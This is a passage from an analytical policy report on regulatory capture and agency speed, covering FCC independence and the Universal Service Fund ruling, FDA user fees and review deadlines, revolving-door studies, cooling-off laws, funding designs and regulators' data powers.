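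Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, tested whether state ownership of the incumbent telecom company and the regulator's independence affected the prices that regulators set. They built a database of regulators' institutional features in the 15 countries then in the EU, covering 1997 to 2003. Newcomers paid higher interconnection prices where the state owned more of the incumbent, but this effect was weaker where the regulator had more features that made it independent of the government.

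"Independence" here means only a regulator's formal separation from the government. A regulator could score well on it and still rely on the incumbent company for cost figures, or employ people who hope to work there. Most revolving-door research is about companies influencing officials through jobs, but here the risk was that ministers would influence the regulator on behalf of a company the government partly owned. An agency might need protection from both kinds of influence.

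The result is good evidence that formal independence can matter when a government has a financial stake in the outcome, but weaker evidence that independence caused the lower prices, because countries choose their own institutions. A government that wants competition may create an independent regulator and also accept lower profits at the incumbent. Broader research on European network industries has often found no correlation between the formal quality of regulators and how well the markets perform.

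A 2007 scorecard of 19 European countries linked state ownership and a lack of independence from government to less effective regulation, according to Comms Business' *Telecoms watchdogs lack powers to fight monopolies*. But a trade association of the incumbents' competitors commissioned the scorecard, which rated regulators largely on whether they had helped competition.

The FCC's experience suggests that a regulator with formal protection from the government can still change direction after an election, because the new president chooses who fills its vacant seats. In *A Modest Proposal To Reform the Federal Communications Commission* (1974), Henry Geller recommended 15-year terms without reappointment because he thought the FCC identified too closely with powerful companies. These terms would also have slowed the changes of majority behind the net neutrality reversals, but they would have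 kept poor commissioners in office longer.

### Delegating to a private administrator

The 1996 law left broadband's status unclear but gave the FCC much clearer instructions on universal service. It requires telecom companies to pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The fund exceeds $8 billion, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court upholds FCC's Universal Service Fund authority* (2025).

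The FCC resets the companies' contributions every three months using

contribution = company's projected revenue × (fund's projected expenses ÷ all companies' projected revenue)

For the first quarter of 2022, the contribution factor was 25.2 per cent, so a company expecting $100 million in revenue owed the Universal Service Fund $25.2 million. The FCC announces the figure and has 14 days to change it before it takes effect.

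Consumers' Research, a non-profit, argued that Congress had unlawfully given away its taxing power because the statute set no maximum rate, but six of the nine justices disagreed in the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress may delegate if it provides an "intelligible principle", which means making clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power. It must give more guidance when the agency's decisions affect the whole economy than when they concern a narrow technical question. The test is lenient, and *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a commentary in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that the court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

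Congress had described universal service as an "evolving level" of service that the FCC should update as technology advances. But it also said whom the subsidies should help and told the FCC to look for services that are essential, affordable and already used by most households. The FCC could therefore respond to new technology without redefining the programme's purpose. It had no such guidance on the central question in net neutrality, which was whether broadband companies should be common carriers.

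The case also tested how far an agency can rely on a private body. A non-profit company owned by an association of telecom carriers runs the fund day to day. It estimates the fund's expenses and adds up the revenue forecasts that carriers submit, and the FCC uses these figures to set the contribution. In 1936 the Supreme Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. Four years later, it allowed boards of coal companies to propose prices that a government agency could approve, reject or change.

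The justices decided that the fund's administrator resembled the coal boards in the later case. The administrator "may not make policy", and the FCC appoints its directors, approves its budget and hears appeals against its decisions. Consumers' Research objected that the FCC approved the administrator's projections almost automatically. The court replied that the FCC's power to reject them was enough, however readily it approved them. It added that there might be few public changes because the two bodies had already settled their differences informally.

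That is a sensible legal test, but it doesn't rule out dependence on industry for information. An agency can have full authority to reject an industry body's figures and still lack the staff to notice that they are wrong. The risk is modest when the body mainly adds up forecasts and estimates costs under detailed FCC rules. It would be greater if the body drafted technical standards, because officials would have to judge its technical choices as well as check its calculations.

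Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, warned separately that delegating power to independent agencies raises "substantial questions" under the Constitution that delegating it to the president does not.

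## Did paying for faster drug reviews weaken the FDA?

The FDA took seven years on average to write the rules in GAO's sample, but it now decides on most new drugs within about a year. In the late 1980s, the median new drug waited 29 months for approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017). Congress passed PDUFA in 1992, which let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewing their applications faster.

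The act is the closest thing to an experiment in paying a regulator to work faster. It has a clear start date, review times fell sharply afterwards, and researchers have had three decades to see what happened to the drugs. But Congress gave the FDA more staff, deadlines and a new source of funding at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

### The bargain

In their history of the fee programme, Woodcock and Junod cite a 1983 FDA study that repeated the many concerns the agency had raised for at least thirty years about whether charging companies was wise or workable. By the early 1990s, however, the FDA had a backlog of overdue applications and too few people to clear it.

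In the 2025 fiscal year, companies paid the FDA $4.3 million for each application with clinical data and half that for each one without, according to the slides from the agency's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). They also paid an annual fee of about $404,000 for each approved product. The FDA pools this money and uses it mainly to employ reviewers.

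In return, the FDA promises to act on 90 per cent of applications by a deadline. For a novel drug, the deadline is now 12 months after the company applies, or 8 months for a "priority" drug that could greatly improve the treatment of a serious condition. Paying the fee does not guarantee approval, because the FDA can also meet the deadline by turning the drug down.

The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its next set of promises with the industry and sends them to Congress in a "commitment letter". No law compels the FDA to meet its deadlines, as KFF Health News noted in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines* (2008). But if the FDA kept missing them, it would have a hard time at the next negotiation.

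From 2018 to 2024, the FDA met its review deadline for 85 to 100 per cent of novel drugs each year. KFF Health News reports that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees, reports in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) that the median approval now takes 12 months for standard drugs and 8 for priority ones. It adds that 70 per cent of new medicines once reached patients abroad first, whereas about 70 per cent now win approval first in the United States. The review times include both averages and medians, so they can't form a single series, but nobody seriously disputes that reviews became much faster.

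The FDA also became much more dependent on the companies' money. Fees covered 7 per cent of the cost of the drug review programme in 1993 and 78 per cent in 2024. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* lists spending of $1.36 billion from fees and $399 million from taxpayers, so fees covered about 77 per cent. RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation, reported in 2025 that fees of all kinds bring in about half the budget of the FDA as a whole, which also regulates food and much else.

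According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, Congress meant the fees "to supplement, not replace" public funding. The FDA may therefore spend them only if it also spends at least as much public money on drug reviews as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. That minimum was $288 million in 2025. It prevents Congress from withdrawing public funding entirely, but because it is based on the 1997 workload, companies have paid for nearly all the growth since then.

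Approving more drugs does not bring the FDA more fee revenue. A company owes the application fee when it applies, whatever the FDA later decides. The annual fee applies only to approved products, but a formula in the statute fixes the total that the FDA aims to collect. In 2025 that total was $1,183 million, which the FDA divided among 2,929 products. One more approved product would have lowered the annual fee by about $138 per product without raising the FDA's revenue. If the fees do bias decisions, it is more likely because managers want the fee program renewed smoothly than because any single approval brings in money.

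### Staff, deadlines or dependence?

Each of the three changes could have made the FDA faster, and each would have different consequences for safety.

| Change | How it could alter decisions | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Applications spend less time waiting for someone to read them | Faster decisions without extra safety problems |
| Deadlines | Staff decide before they have settled every doubt | Approvals pile up just before the deadline, and more of those drugs prove unsafe |
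| Dependence on fees | Managers avoid upsetting the companies that negotiate the next renewal | Leniency towards all drugs, growing as the fees' share of the budget grows |

Extra staff have the most benign effect. Waiting improves the FDA's estimate of a drug's harm in Carpenter's model, but the agency learns nothing while an application sits unread. Suppose an application waits 19 months in the queue and then takes 10 months to review. Enough new reviewers could cut the total from 29 months to 10 without reducing the time spent on the review.

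*Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) concluded that the size of the review staff influenced approval times more than the source of the money did. If that is right, Congress could have bought most of the speed with taxes. Fees of $1.36 billion a year come to about $4 per American, so the obstacle was political rather than financial. The result also supports the claim that speed requires experts, at least for approvals, where the evidence is much stronger than it was for writing rules.

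Staffing can't explain everything, because more money doesn't automatically mean more reviewers. The FDA's fee formula includes extra money for hiring when applications increase, but by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the agency's main drug centre had filled one of the four reviewer posts this money was meant to support.

Dependence on fees is the hardest of the three to test, because every company came under the law at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and the fees' share of the budget rose alongside many other changes. One trend is consistent with the idea that this dependence weakened the FDA. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020) reports that the share of newly approved drugs with at least two pivotal trials, the large trials meant to prove that a drug works, fell from about 81 per cent in 1995–1997 to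 about 53 per cent in 2015–2017.

The FDA could have caused that decline by starting to favour the companies that fund it, but there are other possible causes. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one good trial with supporting evidence, and companies have since turned towards cancers and rare diseases, for which large trials are harder to run. More than half of the applications the FDA has accepted since 2020 had some special status, such as priority review or a designation for rare diseases. The decline is a good reason to doubt that the standard of proof has stayed the same, but it is weak evidence about who lowered it.

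Comparing applicants who pay the fees with those who don't could help answer this question. Small companies filing their first application can get a waiver, and drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt. If the FDA were more lenient towards the particular companies that paid, they should do better than similar exempt applicants. But small firms and rare-disease drugs differ from the rest in many other ways. The comparison would also miss a general leniency towards the industry, which is the more plausible worry, because exempt applicants would benefit from it too.

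### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Deadlines are easier to study because they fall at a known point in each review. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that after 1992, FDA approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

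The drugs approved just before a deadline had more problems later than drugs approved at other times. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label, were 4.4 times as high, and the odds that the manufacturer would drop at least one form of the drug were 3.3 times as high.

Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate that drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. If 2 in every 100 drugs approved at other times were withdrawn, the estimate would imply about 10 in 100 for those approved just before a deadline. The interval would imply a range from fewer than 3 in 100 to about 36.

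FDA staff replied in the same journal, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that errors in the data undermined the result. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data, repeated the analysis and maintained that drugs approved just before deadlines still had more safety problems. The exchange should lower confidence in the exact numbers, because so few drugs were withdrawn that reclassifying a handful can change the estimate.

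A later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), used richer data and again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review. Carpenter led both studies, so the second isn't a fully independent check on the first.

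Drugs approved just before their deadlines did worse than a comparison group that included drugs approved after their deadlines. Hurried decisions explain this better than case difficulty does, though they are not the only possible explanation. If the drugs approved just before the deadline did worse only because difficult cases take longer to review, the most difficult cases should have run past the deadline and turned out worst of all.

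All of this could happen without regulatory capture. The damage comes from setting a deadline for a decision without specifying how much the agency must know by then. An agency funded entirely by taxpayers might well hurry in the same way if it had the same deadlines and staff. The industry asked for deadlines and helps negotiate them, but it has no obvious interest in seeing its own drugs withdrawn.

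Deadlines may also do harm in some cases without making new drugs much more dangerous overall. GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) compared the eight years before the new law with the eight years after it. Safety withdrawals rose only from about 3.1 to 3.5 per cent of approved drugs. Extra staff may have improved some reviews while deadlines made others worse. However, withdrawal is a crude measure, since a drug can injure many people and stay on sale with a stronger warning.

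### What earlier access was worth

Delaying approval of a good drug also harms the patients who would have taken it sooner. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) tried to weigh this harm against the harm done by drugs that should never have reached the market.

The researchers estimated how much companies and patients gained economically from drugs being sold earlier, and converted that gain into an equivalent 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies had submitted in the first ten years of the fees and later withdrawn for safety reasons. This gave what they call an "extreme upper bound" of about 56,000 life-years lost. Even the lowest estimate of the gain is more than three times that loss.

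Philipson and Sun estimate that paying for faster reviews gained society $18 billion to $31 billion, at a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. They put producers' share of the gain at about $11 billion to $13 billion. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the producers' gain alone does not prove capture.

The estimate is a serious argument for speed, but it is less certain than its precise figures make it look. The study calculated life-years from what people were willing to pay for drugs, without counting patients who lived longer, and buyers may not know how well a drug works. The upper bound on harm is extreme only for the withdrawn drugs, because it leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on the market. The gain comes from earlier access, regardless of who pays for the faster reviews. A study of this kind can justify hiring more reviewers without justifying industry money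 or any particular deadline.

Faster reviews can also be beneficial on average even if the last part of the speedup does harm. Suppose that cutting reviews from 29 months to 15 doesn't reduce safety, because it only removes the queue, but that cutting them from 15 to 12 saves few patients and lets through a dangerous drug. The whole reduction would still look beneficial. Philipson's group measured roughly the whole reduction, whereas Carpenter's studies concern the last few weeks, so their findings are compatible.

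The fees had another drawback that neither approach measures well. For the first ten years, Congress directed them to reviews before approval. The 2002 renewal allowed limited spending on monitoring drugs after they went on sale, and the 2007 renewal was the first to pay for a modernised safety system. Companies were funding the reviews that got their products to market, while the monitoring that might remove those products depended largely on money from Congress. This could tilt the agency towards reviews and away from safety monitoring without biasing any single decision, so a study of approvals would miss it.

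### Where reviewers and advisers go

Drug companies might also influence the FDA through reviewers' careers. *Future Jobs of FDA's Haematology-Oncology Reviewers* (Bien and Prasad, 2016) traced 55 people who had reviewed drugs for cancers and blood disorders between 2001 and 2010. Twenty-six had left the agency, and 15 of those (58 per cent) later worked or consulted for drug companies.

*FDA's Revolving Door* (*Science*, 2018) reported that of 16 medical reviewers who had worked on 28 drug approvals and then left the FDA, 11 were working for or advising companies they had recently regulated.

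Both samples are small, and neither study tested whether the people who left had been more lenient than the people who stayed. The patent study showed that researchers can test for leniency, but doing so would be harder at the FDA. A team reviews each drug and senior officials sign off on the decision, so a single reviewer hoping for an industry job has less power than a patent examiner. A cancer specialist who knows how to design trials also has few employers to choose from outside universities and drug companies, so the figures show little more than how closely the FDA and drug companies share a workforce.

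Payments to outside advisers are a related problem. The FDA often asks a committee of specialists to vote on whether a drug is safe and effective, and it usually follows the vote, though it doesn't have to. The agency checks members for financial conflicts before they vote. *Hidden Conflicts?* (2018), by the *Science* journalist Charles Piller, used a public database to examine payments to doctors afterwards. Of 107 physicians who had voted on the drugs in the sample, 40 later received more than $10,000 from the makers of those drugs or their competitors. Twenty-six received more than $100,000, and seven received more than $1 million.

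Much of that money was research funding, which companies would offer leading specialists anyway. Some of it also came from competitors, which would have little reason to reward a doctor for voting yes. But an adviser who expects such money has a reason to stay on good terms with the industry, and a check before the vote can't detect payments made later.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) linked committee members' financial ties to their votes from 1997 to 2011, which the payment counts could not do. Members whose only tie was to the company under review had 49 per cent higher odds of voting for it than members with no ties. Members tied to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. An expert who works with many firms may therefore be safer than one who works with a single firm, which is a problem for rules that only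 count ties. However, the study compared different people, so the ties may not have caused the difference in votes. A specialist might advise a company because they already believe in its drug.

### Reputation instead of capture

Carpenter doesn't think the FDA is captured, although his work on deadlines gave critics of the fees their best evidence. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the agency's influence depends on its standing with doctors, scientists, patients and politicians, and that officials act to protect that standing.

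Approving a dangerous drug is a more visible mistake for the FDA than delaying a good one. The victims of a dangerous drug can be identified, and Congress may hold hearings about them, while patients who suffer because of a delay often never learn that the drug existed. An agency concerned about its reputation will therefore lean towards caution until patients organise. In October 1988, AIDS activists made the victims of delay visible by surrounding the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

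Carpenter (2002), in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*, found that drugs were approved sooner if they treated diseases with wealthier patient groups and more press coverage. The companies that made those drugs benefited, although the pressure came from patients. This finding and the earlier one, that a neutral agency would decide faster on familiar firms, explain much of what looks like favouritism.

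Concern for reputation alone could also lead officials to rush reviews as a deadline approaches. The FDA publishes its on-time record, so lateness is embarrassing, but the public doesn't see a reviewer drop a doubt in the last week before a deadline. Officials might also hesitate to withdraw a drug they had approved, because that would mean admitting a mistake. Both habits would please the drug's maker even if no official intended to favor it.

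Reputation and capture predict different outcomes in some cases. If reputation drives decisions, a little-known company whose drug treats a much-publicised disease should get a quick answer, and a well-connected one whose drug treats an obscure condition should wait. If capture drives them, connections should matter more. The evidence on patient groups favours Carpenter's reputation explanation. But companies help to fund many patient groups, so a company that can't influence the FDA directly may still be able to make delay more damaging to the agency's reputation. The FDA's concern for its reputation would then be a way for companies to influence it, rather than an alternative explanation to capture.

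If the FDA hurries because it fears bad publicity, longer cooling-off periods would not help. Publishing safety outcomes alongside its on-time record might help more, by making a rushed approval as damaging to the agency's reputation as a late one.

### Negotiating the 2027 renewal

The current fees expire on 30 September 2027. The negotiations to renew them for another five years show who takes part in the bargain. The FDA's web page for the renewal, *PDUFA VIII*, listed 57 sessions with the industry and three with patients, consumer advocates and other outsiders between early November 2025 and early January 2026.

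Most of the industry sessions were on technical subjects such as trial design and factory inspections. One group dealt with monitoring drugs after approval.

The FDA's minutes of that group's meeting on 28 January 2026 (FDA, 2026) list six negotiators from two trade associations, PhRMA and BIO. One worked for Johnson & Johnson and another for Amgen. Companies were thus helping to decide how much the FDA would spend on finding faults in their own products. According to the FDA's minutes, patient and consumer groups met FDA staff again on 20 May, for half an hour, to hear that the negotiations had ended.

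The FDA says these talks cover resources and procedure, with "no discussion of policy". That is hard to defend, because the FDA proposed using the fees to bring early drug trials back to the United States, in keeping with the Trump administration's "America First" agenda. It initially proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that first tested a drug in humans abroad, then moved to a discount of about $2 million for those that did so at home, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The White House's aims and the companies' bargaining power both shaped the result, and neither has much to do with drug safety.

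The draft agreement, which the FDA released in August 2026, would halve the application fee for a drug with at least one early trial in the United States. According to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), it would also cut the programme's base revenue by about $48 million, mostly because administrative savings are expected. An outside contractor would assess how well first reviews work, and the FDA would set money aside to restore staffing to its 2025 level.

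The proposed PDUFA VIII agreement would let the FDA extend a review deadline once, at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Reviewers with an unanswered question could then take more time instead of guessing or refusing approval. Whether they do will depend on whether managers, and the companies at the next negotiation, treat an extension as a failure.

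The FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. At the end of the 2025 fiscal year, it had $414 million in unspent fees, of which it couldn't yet spend about $78 million without further approval from Congress. The rest would cover only roughly three months if Congress were late in renewing the fees. A lapse would also hurt companies, because their applications would wait longer, so the FDA and the companies have leverage over each other. Patients have an interest in the outcome but no similar leverage.

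### Reviews in one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, promising a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. A drug qualified by serving at least one of five national priorities: responding to a health crisis, offering an innovative therapy, meeting a large unmet need, moving production to the United States, or being affordable. According to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, companies could submit their data in stages and talk to reviewers more often. A council then discussed the review team's recommendation with senior officials, and the relevant FDA centre made the final decision under the usual legal standards.

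The FDA awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. They include a stronger dose of Novo Nordisk's obesity drug Wegovy, Eli Lilly's obesity pill Foundayo, a Merck cholesterol pill, and Regeneron's gene therapy for a form of inherited deafness. After an executive order in April 2026, the FDA also gave vouchers to three companies developing psychedelic and related drugs for depression and post-traumatic stress. It hasn't approved any of those drugs.

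Critics asked whether vouchers went to companies that had done what President Trump wanted, such as lowering their prices. This is hard to settle because affordability was one of the five published priorities, so a company that cut its prices at the president's request also met an official criterion. Ordinary review deadlines apply to every applicant in a category, but senior officials chose the voucher recipients one by one, using criteria broad enough to fit most important drugs. That discretion makes it easier for companies to seek favours and for politicians to seek concessions.

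This speed worried some experts. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a conference report. Some of the time saved is probably harmless, because reviewers can start on early data before the full application arrives. But a deadline one-sixth as long as the usual one leaves reviewers far less time to deal with doubts that arise late in a review, and the studies of ordinary deadlines suggest that such doubts matter. It is too soon to know whether these approvals were sound, because the withdrawals and warnings that the earlier studies relied on took years to appear.

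The programme may not last long enough to provide that evidence. Marty Makary, the commissioner who launched it, left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. According to McGovern, Reuters reported on 12 November that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department insisted that it was continuing and that officials were revising it after a public hearing in June. The two most recently approved voucher drugs didn't go through the council. One of them, a treatment for pancreatic cancer, took about as long as breakthrough cancer drugs normally do. Career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme.

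## Which safeguards limit capture, and what do they cost in speed?

A safeguard against capture can slow an agency by adding a step to its decisions or by driving away people it needs. Some safeguards do neither, and a few make an agency faster. Most safeguards block only one route of influence, though, and companies can shift their efforts to another. For example, a ban on regulators taking industry jobs doesn't reduce their need for the industry's data.

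### Cooling-off periods

The United States has had laws on moves between government and private employers since at least the late 1800s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. Federal law today mostly lets former officials take new jobs but restricts what they may do in them.

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) describes a one-year rule for senior staff. A former senior SEC lawyer may not write to SEC staff on a client's behalf or attend a meeting with them. But the lawyer may advise the client privately, prepare colleagues for the meeting and discuss SEC matters with members of Congress.

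Many officials avoid this rule by keeping their basic pay just below a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz and his co-authors found that pay clustered just below the threshold in 33 of 166 agencies. When they repeated the test with a fake threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed clustering, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The officials who held their pay down were also good at their jobs, having received nearly 30 per cent more promotions than colleagues on similar pay. They were also more likely to leave and become lobbyists, so the rule misses many of the officials it matters most for.

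Congressional staff responded the same way to a 2007 law with a similar pay cutoff. According to PoliSciData's summary of a 2025 study by Wirsching, staff who stayed below the cutoff became lobbyists more often and had higher starting pay. A rule based on an official's duties would be harder to avoid than one based on salary.

Restrictions seem to reduce leniency among the people they cover. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared SEC enforcement lawyers paid up to $5,000 above the pay threshold with those paid up to $5,000 below it. After the SEC lost its exemption in 2014, lawyers just above the threshold brought more fraud cases and more contested cases, relative to those just below it. However, the share of these lawyers who were below the threshold rose from 64 to 94 per cent. The few who stayed above it may already have cared less about industry jobs, which could explain part of the difference.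 Tenekedjieva's finding that insurance commissioners became stricter when states tightened their laws makes the result more convincing.

Longer bans may have little effect. In a model that Kalmenovitz and his co-authors fitted to their data, a two-year ban would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing the ban would increase leniency by 1.7 per cent and recruitment by 0.2 per cent. The effects are small partly because staff can still stay below the threshold. The recruitment figures count people regardless of skill, so losing an agency's few best specialists would barely change them.

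### What happened to electricity prices

A more demanding test is whether cooling-off laws help the public. State utility commissions set electricity prices, so if commissioners had been favouring future employers, prices should fall after a state restricts the jobs they can take afterwards. In *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, Law and Long (2012) compared prices from 1960 to 1996 in states that adopted such laws at different times. The laws covered state employees in general and rarely mentioned utility commissioners, so high electricity prices probably didn't prompt them.

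Prices for industrial customers were 5 to 9 per cent lower in the first four years after a law, and then the effect disappeared. Prices for households and commercial customers showed no reliable change. Even the temporary effect may be smaller than it looks, because by the same measure industrial prices in these states were already 3 to 4 per cent lower in the five years before the laws, although that difference could be due to chance.

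Law and Long suggest that electricity companies have thin margins, so commissioners must eventually let them pass on higher costs. The companies may also have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as lobbying harder. Industrial customers could still hire former commissioners, which might explain why only they benefited. In that case, the laws partly replaced one interest group's influence with another's.

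The laws may also have reduced the commissions' expertise. Among 97 commissioners who left between 1994 and 2005, those barred by law from working on their previous cases had served about three years less than the others (the sample average was 6.6 years) and were 40 percentage points less likely to go into the private sector. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, also found that commissioners in states with these laws had less expertise. The 2012 sample is small, and states with such laws may differ in other ways. But a commission that replaces its members more often has to spend more time training them, so a cooling-off period can slow decisions even though it adds no step to the process.

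Many utility commissioners still move to the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions* (2023) reports on a study of commissioners who served between 2000 and 2020. Half of the 473 whose later careers the researcher could trace took jobs in an industry they had regulated or in related roles such as consulting.

Some economists think movement between regulators and industry can be useful. *Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) uses a theoretical model to show that companies have little incentive to invest if their managers and regulators leave office at the same time. Staggered terms and the prospect of industry jobs can encourage investment, because each side then expects a longer relationship with the other and has reason to protect it. This matters more for a power station that takes decades to pay for itself than for a product that companies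 replace every year.

### Higher pay and borrowed experts

Higher pay makes industry jobs less tempting and helps an agency keep the staff it has trained, without adding delay. But it costs money, and paying officials well is politically difficult. Suppose an agency pays 50 specialists $170,000 each and companies offer them $400,000. Raising each salary by $80,000 would cost $4 million a year, a modest sum for a national regulator, but would still leave a gap of $150,000.

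The evidence that higher pay reduces leniency is weak. The SEC gave large raises in 2003 that would have brought many employees under the one-year restriction, so it obtained an exemption. Because the two changes came at about the same time, the effect of pay alone is hard to isolate. In Law and Long's small sample, commissioners who earned more relative to their state's average income didn't stay noticeably longer.

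An agency can also borrow experts through secondments, in which a company or university lends someone to the government for a fixed period. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief on AI regulation, describes such schemes in Britain and Singapore, and a Canadian plan to bring in 50 outside leaders from fields such as technology and finance. Secondment is probably the quickest way to acquire scarce knowledge, and it reduces an agency's dependence on what companies choose to tell it.

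Secondment from industry brings the industry's outlook into the agency. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later join an industry support it more in their last year in office, and someone on a one-year secondment is in their last year the whole time. Recusal, which means staying out of decisions about one's own employer, deals with the most obvious conflict but can't do much about a shared outlook. Its focus on the employer fits the finding by Colonnello and colleagues that investors reacted only when a bank's own former employee joined the board directly responsible for that bank.

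Recusal restricts a secondee more when the agency oversees fewer companies. If the agency divides its work equally among ten companies, a secondee from one of them can do 90 per cent of that work, but if it oversees only two, the secondee can do half. A secondee's knowledge also leaves with them unless permanent staff have worked alongside them. Secondments are therefore more useful for getting an agency started than for running it.

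### Who sets the budget

How an agency is funded determines who can threaten its budget. Under annual appropriations, the legislature sets the budget. Companies can't withhold the money themselves, but they can lobby legislators to do so. The budget may also lag behind a growing workload.

With a fixed levy, companies pay according to a formula in the statute, for example

company's levy = agency's budget × (company's revenue ÷ industry's revenue)

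If an agency needs $100 million and divides the bill by share of industry revenue, a company with 30 per cent of that revenue owes $30 million, whatever the agency decides about its products. When fees are negotiated, as they are at the FDA, the agency and the companies bargain over both the money and the service, which gives companies a regular opportunity to influence the agency's priorities.

The levy formula doesn't determine who sets the total. If the legislature sets it each year, the levy has most of the weaknesses of appropriations. If the statute ties the total to the workload, such as the number of applications, the agency can hire when it needs to without asking the legislature or the industry. This is the most promising design for speed, but it works less well where companies can choose their regulator, as US banks partly can when they choose a state or federal charter. A supervisor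 that depends on a bank's fees then has a reason to keep the bank from leaving.

Little research directly compares the three designs. Insurers pay for their own examinations, but commissioners under this system differed in strictness depending on where they later worked, so funding alone doesn't determine leniency.

Financial independence from politicians doesn't guarantee independence from industry. The agencies where Kalmenovitz and colleagues found staff holding down their own pay were more likely to manage their own budgets and to issue rules without White House review. The researchers don't claim that this autonomy caused the behaviour. Companies may simply be keener to hire staff from more powerful agencies. But agencies with the freedom to act quickly also seem to face a stronger pull from industry, which makes safeguards on careers more important for them.

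### Finding out the facts

A regulator that can demand data depends less on what companies volunteer. In *Comments on Ross Levine's paper*, Howard Davies, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) until 2003, illustrates the need for this power with credit default swaps. These contracts insure a lender against a borrower's failure to pay. The total outstanding grew from roughly $3 trillion when Davies left to more than $60 trillion by the end of 2006. In his last major speech as chairman, he had argued that regulators needed to know how such instruments were used and where the risk had ended up.

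Better data might not have been enough, because Davies also recalls that many regulators believed markets corrected themselves and a firm's managers were the best judges of its risks. A regulator who believes this can look at worrying figures and do nothing. The power to compel data therefore prevents information dependence but not cultural capture. If officials ask narrow enough questions to avoid the overload that Wagner described, the power should usually save time, because they needn't negotiate for each document.

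Officials also need to be able to check what they receive. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three US public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers, in work that Moss and Carpenter review in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. The health agencies were more independent of their industries, which Cuéllar credits partly to the scientific expertise they had built up in-house. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers few agencies and the politics of guns differ from the politics of food and medicine.

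State bank supervisors that spent more on training were closer to the stricter federal standard, and drug reviews became faster as the FDA's review staff grew. An agency that can run its own tests also doesn't have to wait for a company's results or trust the company's summary of them. But building a laboratory or testing team takes years, so the gain in speed comes later. The agency also has to keep the people who run it, which depends partly on pay.

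In-house testing also carries a risk of capture. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a company has reason to buy an agency's silence when the agency knows something that the legislature doesn't. A regulator with its own test results has more of this private information. Publishing the results by default, with narrow exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details, would give companies less reason to buy its silence.

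Published meeting logs are meant to counter private lobbying. The FCC's contact records show who lobbied it, whereas White House review left no consistent record of who had asked for changes. According to von Knebel, Peru's telecom and energy regulators publish a table of the comments they receive, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. Such records take officials a little time and add no step before a decision. They make capture easier to prove, though there is little evidence that they prevent it.

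A log is useful only if somebody reads it. Moss and Carpenter cite research on three cases in which poorly organised groups defeated well-organised ones in Congress after alarming press reports. For example, after the press reported on contamination at Love Canal, Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980 despite strong objections from the chemical industry.

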